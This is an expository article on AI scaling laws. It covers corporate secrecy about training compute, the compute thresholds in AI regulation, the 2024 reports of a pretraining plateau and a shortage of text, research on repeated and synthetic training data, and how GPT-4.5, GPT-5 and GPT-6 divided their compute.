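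In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the questions and raised the standard for several others. There are also signs that companies are disclosing less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed a training compute of $6\times10^{23}$ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. The share of companies willing to prepare a report for the index dropped from 74% to 30%. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29.

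OpenAI and Anthropic reversed part of this policy in November and December 2026, when they published loss curves for their own models.

### What the law requires

Governments in Europe and the United States have used training compute to decide which developers to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, which GPT-4's did on the standard estimate. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also use $10^{26}$. Both laws apply their strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

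| Law | What goes to regulators | What developers must publish |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice when a model meets the threshold; on request, technical documentation including parameters, training compute and training time; reports of serious incidents | A summary of the content used for training |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use | A safety framework; a report with each new frontier model on its intended uses and, for large developers, its risk assessments |
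| New York RAISE Act | Registration; critical safety incidents within 72 hours | A safety framework |

None of the three laws requires a developer to publish its training compute. European officials can demand the figure, but they have to protect trade secrets, so it may stay within government. The American laws mainly address catastrophic risk, and the public documents they require can omit both training compute and dataset size. The public may still learn that a model has crossed a threshold, but that gives only a lower limit on its compute.

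The thresholds also depend on a link between compute and ability that may be weakening. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued that legislators had assumed larger pretraining runs would remain the main source of progress. A reasoning model gains much of its ability from training after pretraining and from the time it spends on each answer. The European threshold refers to the cumulative compute used for training, and Caputo doubted that this wording could cover such gains without a strained reading. The Act partly allows for this, since the European Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities.

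A fixed compute threshold can become too strict as well as too lenient. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP by 2030, many of them presumably far behind the leaders by then. Anthropic has stated that most of its 2026 models used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, so a threshold at that level would miss them.

### Whether secrecy is justified

OpenAI had a commercial reason for secrecy. A rival that knew GPT-4's size, data and training method could have skipped expensive experiments. Even the compute total has some value to a competitor when it is published with a loss or a benchmark score, because the two together show how efficient a developer's methods are. Wan and colleagues add that companies facing copyright suits over their training data have a good legal reason not to describe it. Anthropic settled one such suit for $1.5 billion.

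OpenAI's safety argument is that the details could help others build powerful models without adequate safeguards. This is persuasive for a full training recipe but much less so for a FLOP count, from which an imitator could estimate the budget needed without learning how to train the model. Patel and Wong rejected the argument altogether. They thought OpenAI kept the architecture closed because competitors could replicate it, and they expected at least eight companies to match GPT-4 soon.

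Their article also shows that secrecy affects academics, journalists and most legislators more than it affects competitors. It appeared less than four months after GPT-4 and offered the model's parameter count, token count and training costs to paying subscribers. Competitors could buy that information, and they could also hire people who had worked on the model. The other groups had to rely on fragments they could not check. Meta and DeepSeek published their compute and kept competing, which makes it hard to believe that the figure itself is a vital secret, although they had less to lose because they were giving away the weights.

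The strongest reason to disclose at least the total training compute is that outsiders can't judge the returns on this spending without it. Wan and colleagues make this argument about cost, which outsiders find very hard to estimate and investors need to know to tell whether a model can pay for itself. The argument applies equally to the scaling law. In June 2024, Patel and Nishball wrote that AI capabilities had generally stagnated since GPT-4 because every model released since had used roughly the same compute, about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP. If they were right, the stagnation was not evidence against the law, because nobody had tested it with more compute. If a laboratory had already trained a much larger model and been disappointed, the stagnation might have been evidence against the law, but only the laboratories knew whether this had happened.

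## 2024: reports of a plateau and the supply of text

In November 2024, three news organisations reported within about a week that large new models had disappointed the people building them. None of the reports gave a loss or an amount of compute, so they did not show that the scaling law had failed, although commentators read them that way. They did show that people inside the leading laboratories had expected better results for the money, and that many blamed a shortage of good text.

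### Orion, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Opus

Orion was OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told staff in May 2024 he expected it to be significantly better. Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati of The Information, a technology news site, then spoke to employees who had used it. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* (2024) quotes the main passages of their story. The employees found that Orion improved on earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. One said it did better at language tasks but might not beat earlier models at coding. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, quotes another passage, according to which Orion might cost more to run than OpenAI's other recent models.

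Bloomberg's account followed a few days later, and NDTV republished it. Two people told Bloomberg that Orion had finished an initial round of training in September and had missed OpenAI's targets. In late summer it had done badly on coding questions that it had not seen in training, which they blamed partly on a lack of code to train on. Three people said that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations, though Bloomberg didn't explain how. Two people described problems with Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in Anthropic's new series. One of them said that Anthropic had trained the model and that it scored higher than the previous Opus, but not by as much as it should have, given its size and the cost of building and running it.

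Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (2024) excerpts a December Wall Street Journal article that describes at least two large training runs for Orion. Each run cost around half a billion dollars in computing and fell short of the researchers' hopes. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected the model around the middle of the year. OpenAI's executives would decide, largely on gut feeling, whether it was good enough to be called GPT-5. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

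All of these sources were anonymous. The one prominent critic who spoke under his own name was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left that year to start another laboratory, Safe Superintelligence. *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), a Reuters story, reports his view that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. "The 2010s were the age of scaling," he told Reuters, and now everyone was looking for the next thing. In December he told an AI conference that data was "the fossil fuel of AI", since there is only one internet. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (Understanding AI, 2024) recounts that only a year before, he had called the data situation "still quite good". His change of mind mattered because he had been one of the earliest believers in scaling, but he gave no measurements, and his new company was working on an alternative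 to scaling.

### The replies

OpenAI declined to comment, and then Altman posted "There is no wall" on X. Anthropic had removed a promise of Claude 3.5 Opus from its website, and a spokesperson said this was a marketing decision to show only available models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a longer answer in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024). He conceded that only inductive inference supported the belief that scaling would continue, but he had seen people predict its end many times and would bet on scaling again. He said a shortage of data could be a limit, but he expected synthetic data or reasoning models to get around it. He also said Anthropic still planned to have a Claude 3.5 Opus, though the company never released one.

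Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws*, explained the missing model differently. They wrote that Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as it should, and that Anthropic kept it in-house to generate training data and score answers for a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet improved a lot while costing about the same to run, so in their view Anthropic had little reason to sell the larger model. In January 2025, Amodei denied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Sonnet's training had involved a larger or more expensive model in any way. His denial doesn't quite settle the matter, because he dated the training to early 2024, which fits the Sonnet released in June, whereas Patel and colleagues were explaining the improved version released in October.

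Understanding AI argued that both stories about Opus could be true. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a new Opus had to be much better than Sonnet to be worth selling. OpenAI had just begun charging $200 a month for the strongest version of o1, its first reasoning model, which shows that some customers would pay for a big improvement. If either company had a dramatically better large model, it would probably have sold it at a high price. This is a good argument that the models were poor value, but it is no reason to think that their losses were higher than the curve predicted.

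### Three meanings of "scaling has stopped"

In late 2024, the claim that scaling had stopped could mean that loss no longer followed the scaling law, that a tenfold increase in compute now produced less improvement, or that compute was growing more slowly. People conflated these claims, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

A break in the loss law would mean that a large run had finished with a higher loss than predicted from smaller runs. No source in the stories described such a miss. Hu and Tong wrote that researchers may not know how a model will perform until its run ends. This uncertainty is more likely to concern abilities than loss, because OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss early in its run. An OpenAI employee insisted in a post quoted by Marketing AI Institute that the traditional scaling laws for pretraining were "absolutely still a thing". Amodei said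 that Anthropic saw no levelling off. Both had an interest in the answer, and neither published a loss curve.

One leaked detail about Orion's training is consistent with the law. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* (2024), a digest from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Orion matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training and then improved less than its developers had hoped. Over the last three quarters of a run, the amount of text a model has been trained on quadruples, but its size stays the same. Under the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla law, quadrupling the text in this way removes only about a quarter of the reducible loss in a large compute-optimal run.

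The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was also a high standard for Orion to meet, because GPT-4 had far more compute than GPT-3, which was trained on too little text. With the refit's constants, reducible loss falls from 0.191 for GPT-3 to 0.084 for a compute-optimal run of GPT-4's size, a drop of 0.108. Outside estimates put GPT-4.5 at roughly 3 to 28 times GPT-4's compute, which would lower the loss by a further 0.016 to 0.037. So even if the law held perfectly, Orion's improvement in loss would have been between a seventh and a third of the previous one, and anyone at OpenAI who expected an equal jump was expecting more than the law predicted.

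The claim that each tenfold increase in compute yielded a smaller improvement is closer to what the anonymous sources said, and it has better support. They were judging capability relative to size and cost, and several independently found it disappointing. The power law explains part of this, since the absolute fall in loss shrinks with every tenfold increase. The quality of the remaining text may explain another part. Patel and colleagues, who were scornful about the supposed plateau, still agreed that developers had exhausted useful sources such as textbooks and documentation, and that most of what remained was of lower quality. A model can get steadily better at predicting mediocre web pages without becoming much more useful to a programmer. When Altman set out OpenAI's plans in February 2025, Fortune (2025) interpreted them as an admission that pretraining on more data no longer gave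 a big enough boost, which is also a claim about usefulness rather than loss.

The slowdown in compute is the easiest claim to confirm, at least for publicly available models. Training compute grew 60-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, in less than three years. By the end of 2024, 21 months after GPT-4, the largest training run with published figures was Llama 3.1 405B, which used only about twice GPT-4's estimated compute. Developers were mostly releasing small and mid-sized models, and Understanding AI points out that Google had not released a new large one since Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a year earlier.

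Slower growth in compute also explains one popular sign of a plateau. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* (2024) noted that open models had caught up with closed ones on the MMLU benchmark, and argued that this would be unlikely if the big companies could turn their investments into better performance. But Patel and Nishball had argued in June that the models released since GPT-4 had all used similar amounts of compute, and if so, they should have similar scores. Practical obstacles also held back larger runs. Patel and colleagues expected the next tenfold increase to need more chips than one data centre could hold, and Hu and Tong mentioned power shortages and hardware failures.

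### The stock of public text

Nearly every account of the disappointments blamed a shortage of text. The standard estimate of the supply comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), an Epoch AI study published five months before the Orion story. It puts the stock of public, human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure counts only text good enough to train on and allows for training on it more than once. The study projects that, on current trends, models will use the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if developers overtrain heavily. Overtraining means giving a small model far more text than is compute-optimal so that it costs less to run.

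This was later than Epoch AI had thought. In April 2024, Stanford's AI Index included the group's older results and warned that companies could run out of text within months. Semafor reported the same week that Epoch AI was revising its forecast and now expected enough public text for five or six more years. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, said that the text on the internet was growing by about 7% a year, while the amount used for training was growing by 200% a year.

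A training set that grows 200% a year triples annually. Starting from Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024, it would reach 100 trillion tokens in under two years, 300 trillion in under three and 1,000 trillion in under four. The tenfold uncertainty about the stock therefore changes the date when training sets would match it by only about two years, and the forecast depends mainly on whether the tripling continues.

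A compute-optimal run needs less text than these trends suggest. The table shows how much text such a run needs under the two versions of the Chinchilla law and under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

| Law | Tokens at $10^{26}$ FLOP | Tokens at $10^{27}$ FLOP | Compute that calls for 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit of 2024 | 16 trillion | 50 trillion | $3.9\times10^{28}$ FLOP |
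| 20 tokens per parameter | 18 trillion | 58 trillion | $2.7\times10^{28}$ FLOP |
| Chinchilla, unrounded constants | 39 trillion | 137 trillion | $4.2\times10^{27}$ FLOP |

Even the most data-intensive of the three reaches 300 trillion tokens only at about 200 times GPT-4's compute, and the highest estimate of GPT-4.5's compute is 28 times GPT-4's. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have run out of public text in general. The calculation gives a general shortage at Orion's scale only if the bottom of the range for the stock, 100 trillion tokens, is combined with the unrounded constants and the highest estimate of GPT-4.5's compute.

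OpenAI lacked particular kinds of text. Bloomberg's sources mentioned code. On the podcast, Amodei said that the internet could supply hundreds of trillions of words, but that much of it was repetitive or was drivel written for search engines. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI was hiring programmers and mathematicians to write new material and explain their thinking as they went. The newspaper calculated that a thousand people writing 5,000 words a day would need months to produce a billion tokens. At that rate, replacing the 13 trillion tokens that GPT-4 is thought to have been trained on would take more than 5,000 years, so writing by hand can fill specific gaps but cannot produce enough text for pretraining.

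There is also a great deal of data outside the public web. Patel and colleagues estimate that Meta alone holds about 100 times as much data as the public internet, though it would need a lawful way to use it. They also estimate that people upload 720,000 hours of video to YouTube every day. It is unclear whether a token of video is worth nearly as much as a token of good text.

### What repeated text is worth

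A developer that runs short can train on the same text several times. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues built this into the Chinchilla law in 2023 by replacing the number of tokens with an effective number:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1-e^{-r/R^{*}}\right)\right]$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $r$ is the number of passes after the first, and $R^{*}$ is a constant that they estimated at about 15. The first repeat is worth nearly as much as new text, and each later one is worth a little less. Four passes over a corpus are equivalent to one pass over about 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes are equivalent to one pass over about 11 times as much. The limit is about 16 times as much, however many passes are made. This is the origin of a rule of thumb that training on the same text four times gives almost the same quality as training on fresh text.

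More recent experiments are less encouraging for large models. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on between 30 million and 30 billion fresh tokens from an open corpus called Dolma 3. They then added up to 120 billion "derived" tokens, which were either repeats or paraphrases written by a small language model. For each run they worked out how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. The ceiling $R^{*}$ turned out not to be a constant:

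$$R^{*} = K\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{\rho}N^{\sigma}$$

$D$ is now the number of fresh tokens. For repetition, $\ln K = 10.93$, $\rho = -0.42$ and $\sigma = -0.41$; for paraphrases, the values are 30.50, −1.52 and −1.30. Both exponents are negative, so derived text is worth less to a larger model or to one that already has plenty of fresh text. The next table gives the ceiling at 20 fresh tokens per parameter.

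| Model size | Most that repetition can add | Most that paraphrases can add |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters | 14 times the fresh text | 35 times |
| 600 million | 4.0 times | 0.7 times |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 times | 0.03 times |
| 1 trillion (extrapolated) | 0.2 times | almost nothing |

For the model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion fresh tokens, Qin and colleagues' constants give a loss of 2.71 after one pass. The floor accounts for 1.35 of this, the model's limited size for 0.67 and its limited text for 0.69. Unlimited repetition is equivalent to having five times as much text, which halves the text component and lowers the loss to 2.36.

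The same formula shows which resource limits a run. Qin and colleagues call a run compute-bound when further passes over the text would still help, data-bound when more repetition would barely help and only new text would, and model-bound when the size term dominates and the developer needs a larger network. They find that the four-pass rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained on about the Chinchilla amount of text; larger models should be trained with fewer passes.

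The bottom row of the table extends the law to a model nearly 1,700 times larger than any in the experiment, and the 95% interval for $\sigma$ runs from −0.55 to −0.35, so the figure of 0.2 could easily be off by a factor of several. The direction is more trustworthy, because a separate experiment found the same one. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a few hundred million unique tokens, with as much compute as each model could use. The Chinchilla law adds a size term to a data term, which implies that halving the text hurts every model by the same amount, but in their experiments it hurt larger models more. A formula they call SoftQ, which ties the two terms together, fitted the results better and predicted runs left out of the fit more accurately.

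Some of the damage from repetition comes from unsuitable training settings. A network that sees the same documents many times begins to memorise them, and its loss on new text gets worse. The usual remedy is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, making it harder to store details that appear only once or twice. Xu and colleagues trained a 257-million-parameter model on 100 million unique tokens. Its loss was 3.88 with the customary weight decay of 0.1 and 3.42 with a much stronger setting. Muennighoff and colleagues had used the customary setting throughout.

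Xu and colleagues then added a second task to each training step, in which the network predicts the next token with a random share of the earlier ones hidden. This lowered the loss of their largest model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the technique helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. It needs an extra pass through the network at every step, so it makes sense for developers with more compute than text.

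### A shortage at $10^{27}$ FLOP

These laws allow a rough estimate of how much a shortage of text would raise a frontier run's loss. Suppose a developer has $10^{27}$ FLOP, 50 times GPT-4's compute, but only the 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta had in 2024. The table uses the refit's constants, under which a compute-optimal run of GPT-4's size has a reducible loss of 0.084.

| Plan | Model size | What the text is worth | Reducible loss |
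|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited fresh text | 3.3 trillion parameters | 50 trillion tokens | 0.042 |
| About three passes, 2023 law | 3.3 trillion | 48 trillion | 0.042 |
| About three passes, 2026 law | 3.3 trillion | 19 trillion | 0.050 |
| One pass, larger model | 10.7 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 0.045 |

Even the worst of these plans keeps about four-fifths of the improvement over GPT-4. With the unrounded Chinchilla constants, the amount of text matters more, but the single-pass plan still keeps nearly three-quarters of the improvement. The calculation is rough because it combines constants from different corpora and ignores the quality of the text. Still, a shortage of this kind would slow the fall in loss but seems unlikely to stop it.

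The single-pass plan produces a model more than three times as large as the compute-optimal one, so every answer takes about three times as much computation, a difference that doesn't appear in the loss. Patel and colleagues wrote that the trillion-parameter models of 2024 had received fewer tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla law recommends. A shortage of text may therefore have affected the laboratories partly by leaving them with models that were better than their predecessors but too expensive to serve. Bloomberg's source said something close to this about Claude 3.5 Opus.

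### Synthetic data

Developers can also have models write new training text. Qin and colleagues review several favourable studies. In one from 2024, rewriting web documents in more structured styles made pretraining about three times faster. In another from 2025, a mixture with about 30% rephrased text made pretraining five to ten times faster. But Qin and colleagues themselves found paraphrases ineffective for models of 7 billion parameters or more.

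These findings can be reconciled because a speed-up reduces the compute needed to reach a given result, while Qin and colleagues measured how good a model can get from a fixed corpus with unlimited compute. A paraphrase can help a model learn a document sooner but still add little in the end, because it contains no new facts. Qin and colleagues also used a paraphrasing model with only 1.7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might do better.

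Leaks from the laboratories were mostly negative. OpenAI had trained Orion partly on text from GPT-4 and o1, and an employee warned that this could make the new model resemble the old ones, according to The Decoder's summary of the original story. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports that Google was also disappointed with synthetic pretraining data.

Synthetic data has a better record where something other than the model can check it. Patel and colleagues describe the standard method for code, rejection sampling, in which a model writes several solutions to a programming task, software runs each one against a set of tests, and only the solutions that pass go into the training set. Meta used a similar check when it had a model translate Python programs into PHP, for which it had too little public code. The tests add information that the model lacked about which of its attempts were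 right. Amodei's example on the podcast was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go without studying any human games, because the rules alone determine who has won. Answers in most subjects can't be checked this way, but those in mathematics and programming can, and by the end of 2024 the laboratories were putting more of their compute into training on such problems.

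## 2025: GPT-4.5, reinforcement learning and a smaller GPT-5

GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, was the first publicly available OpenAI model pretrained with far more compute than GPT-4. It answered more factual questions correctly than its predecessors, but it was so expensive to run that within two months OpenAI announced it would stop offering it to developers. GPT-5, released in August, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Larger pretraining runs probably still improved models about as much as before, but reinforcement learning had become a far cheaper way to improve them. This explanation is more likely than the conclusion some commentators drew, that pretraining was finished as a source of progress.

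### A run well beyond GPT-4

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4.5's size or compute. Outside estimates range from about 3 to 28 times GPT-4's compute. Only the higher estimates, which are based on the hardware, help in judging returns. Epoch AI assumed that the run lasted from about May to September 2024 and that an H100 chip rented for $1.50 to $3 an hour. Those prices, combined with its ranges for the number of chips and the length of the run, give a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion.

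OpenAI's staff described GPT-4.5 as a tenfold step up from GPT-4 in training compute. Under the company's naming convention, each whole number in a GPT model's name stood for about 100 times more training compute, so half a number stood for about ten times more. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave the same figure in an interview reported in The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*. He seems to have been counting efficiency gains as well as computing power, though, so raw compute may have grown by less.

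OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) compares the model with GPT-4o, OpenAI's everyday model in 2024, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to improve that working. The table below also includes o1 for the two tests of factual recall. The PersonQA scores come from GPT-4.5's system card, a safety report that OpenAI (2025) published on the same day.

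| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 47% (o1) |
| PersonQA (facts about people) | 28% | 78% | 55% (o1) |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% (o3-mini) |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% (o3-mini) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% (o3-mini) |
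| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% (o3-mini) |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test. It also beat o1 at recalling facts, which a model learns mostly in pretraining. The reasoning models did better in mathematics and science, but o3-mini answered only 15% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and did badly at the freelance programming jobs.

OpenAI's table does not include the original GPT-4, the natural baseline for judging a tenfold step. When Anthropic launched its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it listed GPT-4 at 35.7% on GPQA, half of GPT-4.5's score. Some of that gain must come from two years of better data and post-training.

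In the system card, OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest language model but "not a frontier model", because it did worse than o1 and o3-mini on most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, tested an early version for a week and placed it between GPT-4o and o1. METR estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about 30 minutes. Human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's 57% to 63% of the time, depending on the kind of question.

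OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $5 and $15 for the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o. The output price was two and a half times GPT-4's in 2023. At launch, OpenAI told developers that it might not keep such a compute-intensive model available to them. In mid-April it announced that API access would end in July.

### Disappointing as a product, on trend as an experiment

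GPT-4.5's developers said that the scaling law had held. According to Chen, OpenAI projects a new model's performance from all its earlier models, and GPT-4.5 matched the projection. He also said that its benchmark gains over GPT-4 were about as large as GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5. Chen had a strong incentive to say this, and OpenAI published no loss figure alongside the model for outsiders to check.

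In April 2025 OpenAI published a conversation among the people who built GPT-4.5, which Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* summarises. They judged the model mainly by its loss on held-out text such as the company's own codebase. They also said that OpenAI was "no longer compute constrained" on the best models it could produce. The limit was now data, at least of some kinds, which fits the evidence that OpenAI was short of particular kinds of text rather than text in general. They expected future progress to come from many small improvements of 10 or 20% in how much a model learns from each token. They estimated that current models need about 100,000 times more text than people do to learn language.

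*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* is an outside attempt to check Chen's claim. It uses the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released over eight months in 2024. They range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Meta's methods changed little in that time, so differences in their scores mainly reflect compute. The essay fits a trend of benchmark scores against compute for these models and extends it to $2.5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, ten times its estimate of GPT-4's training compute. GPT-4.5 scored at or above the level the trend predicts.

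The check depends heavily on that tenfold figure. If GPT-4.5 used only three times GPT-4's compute, it did much better than the Llama trend, and if it used 28 times, it may have done worse. The comparison also assumes that OpenAI's methods were about as efficient as Meta's. A second version starts from GPT-4 and assumes that better methods quadruple the value of each FLOP every year. That is a factor of 16 over two years, which makes GPT-4.5's effective compute 160 times GPT-4's. The results are similar, but they show that a tenfold increase in compute alone can't explain GPT-4.5's whole lead over GPT-4.

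Customers compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and o3-mini rather than with a trend line. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* describes o3-mini as 50 times cheaper than GPT-4.5. Two former employees told Fortune that OpenAI had meant GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5, but that it never showed enough across-the-board improvement to justify the name. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. He called this "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer.

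Sceptics can reasonably add that OpenAI never applied the training behind o1 to GPT-4.5 and sold the result, as it could have done if GPT-4.5 was a better base model. Cost is the obvious reason. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens to answer one hard question, which would cost $1.50 at GPT-4.5's price, compared with 15 cents at GPT-4o's. Reinforcement learning on so large a model would also have been expensive, since the model has to write out every practice attempt. The two readings of GPT-4.5 are therefore compatible, because it was probably about as good as expected from its compute but not good enough to justify its price.

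### Grok 3 and Llama 4 Behemoth

Two other developers attempted very large pretraining runs at about the same time. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 3 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at $4.6\times10^{26}$ FLOP, about 22 times GPT-4's. The estimate is based on the hardware, the training time and statements by xAI and Musk. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP.

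Its successor, Grok 4, came out in July. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought xAI had tried to "brute force" a result with worse algorithms than its rivals had.

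Llama 4 Behemoth was the largest of Meta's Llama 4 models. While Meta was still training it, Epoch AI made a preliminary estimate of its training compute at $5.2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, two and a half times GPT-4's. Meta previewed the model but did not release it in 2025, and Epoch AI noted that it didn't clearly outperform competitors' best models.

Neither case is much evidence about the scaling law, which describes models trained by the same methods on similar text. Between companies, differences in methods and data can easily outweigh a severalfold difference in compute. But the two runs do show that by 2025 a developer could no longer count on a bigger pretraining run to give it a clear lead.

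### Where the next FLOP goes

A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Suppose that a model's ability $S$ rises with the logarithm of the compute spent on each:

$$S = p\ln P + r\ln R$$

$P$ is pretraining compute, $R$ is reinforcement learning compute, and $p$ and $r$ measure how much each kind of training helps. One more FLOP of pretraining adds $p/P$, and one more FLOP of reinforcement learning adds $r/R$. The best division of compute makes these equal, so $R/P = r/p$. If the two kinds of training are equally useful ($p = r$), the developer should use the same amount of compute for each.

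In 2024 developers were far from that balance. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), they had usually used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all post-training. Around September 2024, the methods behind reasoning models made it possible to triple post-training compute and gain at least as much as from tripling pretraining compute. If $p$ and $r$ are equal and $R$ is a hundredth of $P$, the next FLOP of reinforcement learning brings 100 times the gain of the next FLOP of pretraining. Tripling reinforcement learning compute adds 2% to total compute, while tripling pretraining compute nearly triples the total.

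A laboratory in this position would stop enlarging its pretraining runs even if the loss law held perfectly. The incentive is temporary, because reinforcement learning's advantage per FLOP shrinks as it grows. Once that advantage is gone, the developer should enlarge pretraining and reinforcement learning together. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, made the same prediction, writing that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up".

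A shortage of chips made a much larger training run harder to justify. For Transformer, You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them for months. Serving customers took perhaps 44% of the company's compute, and its researchers needed chips for experiments. Committing so much to one run would have been "pretty irresponsible", You said. This is consistent with the builders' remark that compute no longer constrained them, because they were describing what limited the quality of a pretrained model, not what OpenAI would have had to give up to train a much larger one.

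Developers may eventually return to larger models because long reasoning makes answers expensive. A bigger model costs more per token but may need fewer tokens to work through a problem, and *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* argues that at some point it becomes the cheaper option. Pretraining also improves many abilities at once, while the same essay points out that reinforcement learning tends to improve particular skills, sometimes weakening others, so a developer must pay for it separately in each field its customers care about.

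### A smaller GPT-5

Epoch AI's claim that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 is an inference, since OpenAI disclosed neither figure. To illustrate it with round numbers, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. The new methods would then match that model's overall performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

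This explains how a smaller run could match GPT-4.5, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size to get a better one. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time. Scaling up reinforcement learning requires many experiments, which take longer on larger models, and many good practice problems, which people have to design or collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller base model.

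The claim covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 did. Also, if a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, the small model benefits from compute that isn't counted in its own total.

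GPT-5 fit a wider pattern in which the best models were no longer the biggest. Epoch AI estimates that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, although the industry's largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year.

### The forecast for GPT-6

In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that this would not last. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and any further increase would be limited by the total compute available for training. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger runs and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. It said the main things that could prove it wrong were shortages of good pretraining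 data and of practice problems.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark told reporters that it was the company's largest training run and its first pretrained on more than 100,000 chips at Stargate, its data centre project in Texas. This strongly supports the forecast, unless Clark was measuring size by something other than compute.

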